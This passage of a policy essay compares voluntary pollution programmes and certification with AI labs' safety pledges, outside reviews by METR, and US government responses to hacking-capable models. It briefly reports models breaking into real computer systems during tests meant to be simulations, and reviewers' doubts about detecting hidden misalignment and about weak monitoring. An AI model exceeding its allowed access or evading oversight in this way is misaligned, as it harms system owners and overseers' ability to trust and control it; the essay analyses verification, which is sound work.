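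Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), an earlier draft with a slightly different sample of 935 plants, found that after 2005 the typical plant cut its air releases by roughly half, both among members' plants and among others. Average releases fell by more pounds at members' plants, from about 190,000 to 120,000 a year, than at other plants, where they fell from about 98,000 to 80,000. That difference could easily be mistaken for evidence that the auditors had succeeded, but members' plants had started with far higher releases.

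With further controls, the draft's best estimate of the effect was an increase of about 5 percent. The margin of error runs from a cut of about 12 percent to an increase of about 25 percent, so certification could have had a modest benefit that the data were too noisy to show. The draft also counts every member's plant as certified from 2005, although some companies had until 2007 to complete their audits, which would make any benefit look smaller.

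Responsible Care may have had a delayed effect. Members' releases, relative to those of other plants, were about a fifth lower in 2009 and 2010 than in 2005. Perhaps audits take a few years to change how a plant works. But these were also the years of a deep recession, which may have cut production more at members' plants than at other plants.

Accidents did not clearly fall either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. The earlier study that found Responsible Care reduced accidents measured the effect of the whole programme before certification, while this one measured what certification added, so the findings are compatible. Serious accidents are also rare, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

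The results may have been weak partly because auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require it to reach a particular level of pollution. Laws and regulations also covered a growing share of the activities that Responsible Care required, from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002. By then, members' competitors also had to do much of what members had promised.

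In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits the research he did with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have encouraged the association to bring in auditors, but studies of what followed give little sign that the auditors made members' plants cleaner or safer.

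### What a shared label does to a careful firm

A label that careful and careless firms share can make real restraint unprofitable. Suppose ten firms carry the same safety label, and three of them are careful. Customers would pay an extra $10 million a year to a firm they knew was careful and nothing extra to one they knew was careless. Since they know how many firms are careful but not which ones, they pay each firm an extra $3 million.

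If a careless member spent $2 million a year to become careful, customers would learn that four of the ten were careful and pay each firm $4 million extra. The firm would gain only $1 million from its $2 million, while the nine other members would gain $9 million between them without doing anything. If customers could tell the firms apart, the same effort would earn the firm $10 million. A firm that is already careful has a reason to become careless, because it would save $2 million and lose only $1 million.

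Responsible Care did not lose all its careful firms in its first years, although this logic implies that only careless ones would eventually remain. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving or dirty ones were rushing in. The largest companies had good reason to stay, because a company like DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that improving it can be worthwhile even if others free-ride. By 2002, however, some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme because they could not show further progress once they had adopted all its practices.

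An AI lab that holds back a dangerous capability has the same problem if its only public evidence is a pledge that less careful rivals have also signed. Customers and officials would spread the credit among all the signatories, while the lab alone would bear the cost of its lost sales. It could keep more of the credit by letting outsiders check what it withheld, from whom and for how long. But a disaster at a rival lab could still damage its reputation, as Bhopal damaged the reputations of other chemical companies.

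## Does outside certification make voluntary programmes work?

Responsible Care ran in the United States for about fifteen years before it required its members to undergo outside audits. ISO 14001, the main international standard for environmental management, has offered outside certification since its launch in 1996, so it is a better test of what auditors can do. Some factories are certified and similar ones aren't, so researchers can compare their pollution and inspection records.

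### What the certificate covers

ISO 14001 sets requirements for an environmental management system, meaning the goals, procedures, training and records an organisation uses to control its effects on the environment. A plant must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibilities, and have a way of correcting problems. These systems aim for continual improvement and don't set fixed limits on discharges (Pacific Institute, 2000). A certified paint factory can therefore release more solvent than an uncertified competitor.

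A plant may declare for itself that it meets the standard, but the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes it, strongly encourages plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor checks the plant's records and practices against the requirements and returns every year. According to Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), setting up the system and passing the first audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant, and a government official put the figure for large facilities at about $1 million. The auditor may also find violations that regulators can punish.

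The standard is otherwise lenient. A plant only has to show that it is committed to polluting less and obeying the law more often, not that it does so. There seems to be no penalty for members that fall short. The plant also chooses and pays its own auditor, who therefore has a reason not to be too strict.

### When does a certificate separate careful firms from careless ones?

In Michael Spence's theory of signalling, a college degree can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing useful. This requires that studying be harder for less productive people, and that the extra pay for graduates make studying worthwhile only for the productive ones. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) apply the same reasoning to ISO 14001 in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*.

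Suppose certified plants get extra business worth $100,000 a year. A careful plant already keeps good records, so certification costs it $60,000 a year. A careless plant would have to build a system from scratch, which would cost $150,000 a year.

| | Careful plant | Careless plant |
|---|---|---|
| Extra business | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of certification | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Profit or loss from certifying | +$40,000 | −$50,000 |

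Only the careful plant certifies, so buyers can tell the two plants apart. But if a lenient auditor accepts a folder of policies that nobody follows, the careless plant might spend only $80,000 to certify. It would then make $20,000 by certifying, and buyers could no longer use the certificate to tell which plant is careful.

The signal can also fail because the standard is useful. Suppose the careless plant spends the full $150,000 on a proper system, which saves it $70,000 a year in wasted solvent. As before, certifying earns it $20,000. Buyers still can't tell the plants apart, although the careless one now wastes less solvent. King and colleagues call it a paradox that the more a standard's practices help poor performers, the less likely its certificate is to identify good ones.

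### Do certified plants break the law less often?

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities large enough to count as major sources of air pollution. By the end of 2001, 151 of them had ISO 14001 certificates. The researchers measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility was breaking clean-air rules.

Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 percent, a difference of about four days a year. These averages can't both be right, because the paper also gives 11.4 percent as the average for all facilities, 96 percent of which were uncertified. Facilities that had always obeyed the rules, or always broken them, were the least likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash therefore corrected for which facilities joined, and for earlier violations, inspections and size, and estimated that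 certification cut the time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

Most of the estimated benefit thus comes from the correction. The correction implies that, without ISO 14001, the certified plants would have been out of compliance almost a fifth of the time, far more than their neighbours. It relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its decision to certify but have no direct effect on compliance. Potoski and Prakash defend this by noting that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than limits on emissions. But a plant with higher emissions may also have more pollution-control equipment that can fail and put it out of compliance. The result holds without this assumption, but it then depends on the mathematical form of the model. The 95 percent confidence interval is also wide, from about 4 to 52 fewer days.

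If the benefit is real, it has two plausible explanations. Some managers break rules because they don't know about them, and a management system may alert them before they do. Others break rules deliberately, which is harder to hide if an auditor comes every year. Potoski and Prakash offer both explanations as conjecture, since their data don't show what happened inside the plants.

A companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, looked at emissions instead of legal compliance. It found that, among more than 3,000 facilities, certified ones reduced their pollution more than the others. The "weak swords" are the standard's weak monitoring and penalties. Together, the two papers are the best evidence that even a fairly lenient programme can do some good.

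### Dirtier plants were more likely to certify

King and colleagues tested whether the certificate identifies cleaner plants. They followed 7,899 American manufacturing plants from 1995 to 2001, about 7 percent of which eventually became certified. They scored each plant's toxic waste relative to its size and industry, as King and Lenox had done for Responsible Care.

On average, certified plants scored 0.18 standard deviations worse than the rest. The gap is modest, but if certification signalled good performance, certified plants should have scored better. Some of the standard's drafters had told Congress that it would identify companies with superior environmental performance, but King and colleagues conclude that it did not.

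Plants with distant or foreign buyers were more likely to certify, as were plants whose owners also owned a potential buyer. Carmakers' suppliers were also more likely to certify, after Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced that they would favour certified plants. Yet plants with distant buyers were no more likely to have a management system. King and colleagues infer that plants used the certificate to show distant customers something those customers couldn't easily check for themselves.

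Those customers could reasonably infer that a certified supplier was working on its pollution, but not that it polluted less than its competitors. Certified plants were more likely to have a working management system, and plants with one improved their score by about 0.08 standard deviations the following year.

King and colleagues found no significant improvement from certification itself, but they used a stricter threshold for significance than most researchers do. They estimated an improvement of 0.06, with a standard error of 0.03, which is close to significant at the usual threshold. Few plants had been certified for long, so any benefit may have been too recent to detect.

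### Certificates without much behind them

Certified organisations can also behave in very different ways. Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations and found a gap between what managers said about the system and what happened in practice.

This gap can hide a benefit. Plants that implement the standard well perform better environmentally than uncertified plants, but those that implement it poorly do not. When researchers combine the two groups, certified plants no longer differ significantly from uncertified ones. This may partly explain why studies of ISO 14001 disagree, since their samples could contain different proportions of poor implementers.

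In 2020 Artitzar Erauskin-Tolosa and colleagues combined the published studies and found that certification was associated with better environmental performance on average. But a buyer can't tell from an average which kind of certified plant it is dealing with, and combining studies doesn't remove any bias they share.

### Three programmes without certification

The US government's 33/50 Program for toxic chemicals had no outside auditors. Releases fell, but researchers still disagree about why. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found that releases fell significantly after firms joined, but a later study by Vidovic and a different Khanna did not.

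The starting date also made the programme look more successful than it was. The government measured progress from 1988 but did not invite firms to join until 1991, so reductions from the three years before the programme existed counted towards its goal. An auditor could have confirmed that a plant's releases had fallen without knowing whether the pledge was the reason.

Climate Challenge was an agreement in the 1990s between the US Department of Energy and electricity companies, which chose their own ways of reducing greenhouse gases. Potoski and Prakash cite research showing that participants did not cut their carbon dioxide emissions more than other companies. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) looked separately at early and late joiners and found that the early ones, which were under more political pressure, cut their emissions more. The late joiners mostly got the good publicity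 without the effort. A comparison of all members with all non-members would not show this difference.

The American ski industry's programme, Sustainable Slopes, began in 2000 and required even less of its members. Resorts assessed themselves, and the programme had no specific performance standards, outside checks or penalties. Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon (2004) compared ski areas in the western United States using grades from environmental groups, and found that members tended to get lower grades than non-members. A follow-up after five years found that members did no better overall, though they were better at conserving natural resources. Saving water and energy also lowers a resort's bills, so members may have had reason to do this without the programme. The grades reflect what campaigners care about, such as whether a resort is expanding into wild land, and a grader with different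 priorities might have given members higher grades.

These programmes suggest that weak checks attract free riders, but they don't prove that auditors would have kept them out. Certification did not clearly reduce pollution in Responsible Care, and dirtier plants were more likely to seek certification under ISO 14001.

### Promises work better when inspectors are watching

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied what makes firms keep such promises. They followed American plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when government inspectors kept a close watch on them and their competitors. Plants that had committed under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to follow through, perhaps because they only wanted to make the threat go away. So were plants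 with a poor record of obeying the law.

ISO 14001's results may depend on the same kind of surveillance. Every plant in Potoski and Prakash's sample was subject to clean-air laws and had to report its toxic releases, and plants that were inspected more often were more likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would still work if regulation were weaker. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the standard in AI, because government inspection of AI labs has barely begun and a certificate might do less without it.

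### Did AI companies keep their 2023 promises?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI risks, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. Like ISO 14001, it is a standard for management systems. Certification can show that a lab has procedures for deciding whether to release a dangerous capability, but not that its decisions are wise.

The best-known voluntary programme for AI had no certification. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on models' limitations. None of the eight required a company to withhold a capability. The first version also applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so a company with less advanced models could sign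 without having to do much.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to all 16 companies. A company passed a test if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

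A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish any. Apple also had only five months to act. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, as the early joiners of Climate Challenge did. But the early signers also included most of the leading developers, and the commitments suited those companies better.

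The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The companies averaged 17 percent, or 8 passes out of a possible 48, and 11 of the 16 had none. This commitment matters most to a firm that withholds a model, because a theft could quickly undo the restraint. However, some of these companies hardly develop models of their own, and others may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret.

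The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. It doesn't compare signers with companies that didn't sign, or measure what the signers were doing before 2023. A company could score 80 percent by reporting practices it would have followed anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed their behaviour.

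### What could METR confirm about Anthropic?

METR now reviews some of Anthropic's safety claims using private material as well as published documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the public version of its report and an unredacted draft. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

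METR is willing to criticise the material it reviews. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a different claim. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected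 a higher risk.

METR's reviewers could check whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence. They could also see examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check whether the report had left anything out. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

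METR had much better access for its next review, published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic sets this threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report. An ISO 14001 auditor is in a similar position when a plant writes its own environmental goals.

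Better access for outside evaluators may become normal. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis (Akinai 2026, reporting for a Japanese news site).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the labs. METR works in a research centre that also hosts lab employees, and some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges compares this with accounting, where independence rules would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties. METR's critical findings are some evidence that it isn't too friendly to the labs, but they don't address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Banks can't withdraw a government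 supervisor's access in this way.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem that more independence would not solve. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way of testing it, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks outside reviewers are valuable but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, even as laws and the White House Accord begin to call for it.

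An outside review can still help by making a company examine itself more closely. After searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed some that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. This fits one of Potoski and Prakash's explanations for ISO 14001, that firms sometimes do harm because they haven't noticed a problem.

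### When would accepting a review be a good signal?

Whether accepting a review separates careful labs from careless ones depends on how likely the reviewers are to catch a problem. Suppose a reviewed lab would get $100 million of extra business from customers and officials, and cooperating with the reviewers costs $20 million. A lab with nothing to hide would net $80 million.

A lab with a serious hidden problem would lose a further $400 million if the reviewers found it. If q is the chance of discovery, its expected cost is $20 million plus q × $400 million. This exceeds the $100 million reward only if q is above 20 percent. Below that, the lab with the problem will invite the reviewers in too, so a lab's willingness to be reviewed is little evidence that it has no serious problem.

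Nobody knows q for AI. The METR reviewers' doubts about their own methods in October suggest q may be low for hidden misalignment. It is probably higher for simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, because staff can check the answers against dated records.

### Why non-development is hard to verify

Outsiders can test a lab's claim of non-deployment by using its product as customers. If a lab says it does not sell a hacking capability, testers can open an ordinary account and ask for working exploits. Getting one disproves the claim. Failing to get one is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a more skilful user might get past the safeguards, or the lab might have a secret customer such as an intelligence agency. But the capability has to reach users somehow, so testers can look for it in the product.

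If a lab promises not to develop a model, an outside certifier has nowhere to check that it kept the promise. The model might be running only on the lab's own computers, and outsiders might not know it exists. Anthropic's August report covered an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The public learned about it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A lab that had promised not to build such a model but built it anyway could leave it out of its reports.

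On-site reviewers can look for evidence in training records, computing bills and staff interviews. But they have to show that something didn't happen anywhere, including on rented computers they haven't been told about. Suppose a lab carries out 200 training runs in a quarter and reviewers inspect 20 at random. They would miss a single forbidden run 90 percent of the time. They would do better by concentrating on the largest runs, but small ones can matter too. In Gan's two-country model, a little research was enough to keep the leader ahead.

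Even a complete list of training runs wouldn't show whether a lab had refrained from developing a particular skill. A lab could honestly avoid training its model to hack and still end up with one that hacks well, because general training data can include security material, as Moonshot's did. Reviewers would have to test the model itself to find out whether it had the skill.

Some promises about development are easier to check than others. A lab that halts all large training runs could let reviewers monitor its known data centres, where thousands of chips would have to stand idle or serve customers. In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of promises to slow down. These evaluators could probably detect a large run on computers they can see, but they would find it much harder to check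 a promise to keep building stronger models while avoiding one dangerous skill, because the lab's chips would be just as busy whether or not it kept the promise.

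## Does one firm's restraint lead rivals or lawmakers to follow?

Even a promise that outsiders can't fully check may influence rivals and legislators. If one firm's restraint leads other labs to hold back, or lawmakers to require them to, it can prevent far more harm than it would by limiting the firm's own product alone. But restraint can also persuade people that no law is needed.

### How safety frameworks spread

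A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, drawing on ideas from METR, then called ARC Evals. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such a policy.

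Like the first document, most of the later ones define a level at which a capability, such as help with biological weapons, becomes dangerous, and describe what the company will do when a model reaches that level. The resemblance is good evidence that the other companies borrowed from Anthropic's document, but it doesn't show that they published because Anthropic had.

Governments were also asking for safety frameworks. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced a few days before the summit that it was writing a framework. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the third, in Paris in February 2025. Nine of METR's twelve companies published theirs after the Seoul summit, most of them around the Paris deadline. Anthropic and METR probably shaped what the frameworks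 contained, while the summits had more influence on when the later companies published, and perhaps on whether they published at all.

A framework is also easy to copy, because each company chooses its own danger levels and can change its commitments later. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

Still, the frameworks have had some practical effect. That same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company took a "precautionary approach" and added its most extensive security safeguards so far.

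### Did OpenAI copy the restrictions on Mythos?

After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the tactic fear-based marketing. On April 30 he said that OpenAI would offer its new security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only "to critical cyber defenders", according to *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. This looks like a clear case of a rival following Anthropic's lead.

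But OpenAI had taken a similar approach two months before Anthropic's announcement. On February 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a programme that checked users' identities before giving them more help with security work. Teams that needed still more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI expected many companies to offer models with strong hacking skills soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. Anthropic gave much the same reason for Project Glasswing in April.

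OpenAI expanded the programme on April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) described this as part of a wider shift among AI developers from blocking risky capabilities for everyone to checking who the user is.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack that uses the flaw. The version for vetted defenders writes the attack but won't try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires the strictest vetting, will do both.

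OpenAI didn't expect the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. The public could already use GPT-5.5 with filters, whereas Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's more open approach with Anthropic's. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, it adopted a milder form of restraint.

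OpenAI had several other reasons to restrict the model. Under its own framework, a model that reached the "high" level needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI may also have feared blame if someone used the model to write a working attack. Vetting lets it sell security firms a tool that it couldn't safely offer to everyone, so restraint may even increase its revenue. It also had the government's attention. OpenAI said that conversations with federal and state security officials had informed its approach, and Axios reported in May that the White House was discussing executive action on future releases.

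Mythos may have made OpenAI expand its programme sooner or vet users more carefully, but OpenAI would probably have restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber anyway. There is also little sign that Anthropic's restraint made OpenAI speed up. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement, too soon for OpenAI to have trained it in response. OpenAI might have brought the release forward a little, but outsiders can't tell.

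Some of the copying may have gone in the other direction. When Anthropic later paired a filtered public model with less restricted access for approved users, the arrangement was close to what OpenAI already had. This isn't proof of imitation either, since two companies with the same problem might well reach the same solution separately.

### Do customers reward restraint?

Rivals have more reason to follow a careful firm if customers prefer that firm. The best evidence comes from the weekend after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted a contract. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT uninstalls surged by 295% after DoD deal* (2026) reports figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. US downloads of the Claude app rose by 37 percent on February 27 and by a further 51 percent on February 28, roughly doubling in two days. ChatGPT uninstalls on February 28 were almost four times the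 previous day's number, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

Some people cared enough about the dispute to change apps. But a one-day jump is weak evidence of how many stayed, and a person can delete an app without cancelling a subscription. Claude had also been climbing the charts since an advertising campaign earlier in February, and the news coverage would have brought in curious users whatever they thought of the Pentagon. Those who switched were mostly reacting to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are easier to have an opinion about than how to release a hacking model.

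Sales are even harder to interpret. Anthropic said in April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. But revenue was already growing very fast before the dispute, and much of the growth came from businesses buying coding tools. All of this growth came before Anthropic could have earned anything from withholding Mythos Preview.

After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company told a court that the label could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Some large customers had reasons to leave even if they didn't oppose restraint, since many did business with the government that was punishing Anthropic for it.

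Nobody has shown that customers reward a lab for withholding a dangerous capability. Anthropic's experience suggests that a refusal can win public goodwill while worrying the businesses that provide most of the company's revenue. A rival deciding whether to copy the refusal would probably consider those businesses' reaction first.

### Restraint that keeps the law away

A technical director at the American home appliance makers' association once said that the only way to avoid government regulation was to "move faster than the government". *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this idea. In the model, firms voluntarily clean up just enough that lobbying for a stricter law isn't worth the cost.

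The model has three stages. First, the firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and they can't go back on it later. Next, the public sees their choice and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort because people must learn about the problem, find each other and agree on what to ask for. If the public does campaign, the firms lobby against it, and the resulting law depends on how much effort each side puts in. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods as Cournot competitors.

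Suppose a campaign would cost the public $30 million and lead to a law that cuts pollution by 10 units, with each unit cut worth $10 million to the public. If the firms do nothing, the public gains $70 million from campaigning, after costs. But if the firms have already cut 7 units, the law would cut only 3 more, worth $30 million, which would just cover the cost of the campaign. The public then has no reason to campaign, and the firms avoid having to cut the last 3 units.

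In this example the public ends up with the same $70 million either way, but Maxwell and colleagues find that the public can do better. Under their assumptions, a voluntary cut raises the total that a campaign would achieve, because each unit the firms cut voluntarily reduces the cut the law would require by less than one unit. If the total would now be 11 units, the firms must cut 8 to prevent a campaign. The public then gets $80 million without paying for a campaign, and the firms are better off too.

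That conclusion depends on the firms being unable to undo their voluntary cuts, whereas an AI lab can quickly drop a release policy. It also counts only the welfare of the firms and the people who might campaign for a law, but an attack using an AI model can hurt people in countries that had no say over the law. Even in the pollution model, voluntary cuts can leave pollution further from the ideal level than a law would have. The public is then better off only because it did not have to spend money and effort campaigning for one.

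Firms hold back to pre-empt a law only when the threat of one is moderate. If campaigning for a law is very expensive, no law is coming and the firms have no reason to hold back. If it's very cheap, the firms would have to do almost everything the law would require to pre-empt it, so they may prefer to wait and fight the law. Pre-emption works in more cases when the firms can coordinate, because then they can't free-ride on each other's restraint.

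Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in the American states. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although the chemicals were unregulated. They found lower releases in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, after correcting for the chance that pollution itself makes people join. They took membership as a measure of how likely stricter laws were, and concluded that the threat of regulation had made firms cut back.

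Membership is a rough measure of that threat, because in a state with many conservationists, plant managers may be conservationists too, and local customers may avoid a polluter. The study period also overlaps with the start of the 33/50 Program, which may explain some of the fall. More importantly, the study offers evidence that a threat of regulation leads to restraint, but it doesn't test the other half of the theory, that restraint then prevents regulation.

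In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested how companies' voluntary environmental programmes affect support for government regulation. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand environmental rules. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

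The preferences people state in an experiment may not predict what a legislature does, especially after a disaster or a lobbying campaign. But because the researchers controlled what people read about the companies, they could measure the effect of the voluntary programme itself, which is rarely possible in studies of real legislation.

The result is mildly encouraging for a lab acting alone. One careful company among several careless ones is less likely than a joint pledge by the biggest labs to persuade people that the industry can regulate itself, and so less likely to weaken demand for a law.

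### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Restraint can also accompany a stricter law. People usually cite DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases were used in refrigerators and to make foam, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects life on earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Within a few years, a binding treaty required all industrial countries to do the same.

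DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs can't have led governments to agree the Montreal Protocol, because they had agreed it in September 1987, six months before DuPont's announcement. The treaty already required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman told three American senators that the science didn't justify stopping production. On March 15, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. DuPont announced its phase-out nine days later.

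The treaty came before DuPont's decision and made it easier. Companies had known for years how to look for substitutes, but the substitutes cost more, and few customers would pay extra while cheap CFCs were available. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded, and picked it up again in 1986. Once the treaty limited the supply of CFCs, the substitutes would have a market. DuPont's rivals had to cut production too, so DuPont risked much less by leaving the CFC market. CFCs also made up only about 2 percent of its sales.

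Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont supported regulation partly because it expected to profit from the substitutes. The scientific findings presumably mattered too, because they changed the company's position within three weeks, while the commercial case for substitutes stayed the same.

DuPont may still have influenced governments' decision in 1990 to strengthen the treaty from halving CFCs to phasing them out completely by 2000. It was harder to argue that the world couldn't manage without CFCs once the biggest producer had said it would stop making them. But the new science also gave governments reason to strengthen the treaty, and nobody can say how much difference DuPont made.

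In 1988, DuPont planned to phase out CFC production over about a decade, as substitutes became available, rather than stop immediately. An AI lab that withholds a hacking model has no harmless substitute that does the same job, although it can sell a filtered version for other work. But the lab may share DuPont's interest in making rivals bear the same costs.

### Washington's response to Mythos

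The law firm A&O Shearman wrote that the Mythos model, together with GPT-5.5-Cyber, had effectively reshaped the Trump administration's approach to AI. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), the administration cancelled the signing of a first executive order at the last minute, when technology executives were already at the White House. President Trump signed a revised order on June 2.

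The order created a way for developers to show their strongest models to the government early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may, but don't have to, give the government up to 30 days with such a model before it goes to other trusted partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

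It isn't clear whether the government was responding to Anthropic's restraint or just to what the model could do. A company gets attention when it announces that it won't sell its best product. But if Anthropic had put the model on general sale, officials would also have noticed that it could take over a simulated company network.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everybody. The export controls were a legally binding limit on deployment, but they applied to only one company. Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its rival to Mythos 5, and expanded its partnerships to organisations in seven countries and the EU. Axios could find no clear reason why the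 two companies were treated differently, but mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had played a part.

A rival watching these events would have learned that Anthropic's earlier caution had not protected it. If anything, the government restricted the company that had warned most loudly about its own model.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they agreed to set up:

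- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies agreed on dates for these steps at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. They must form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

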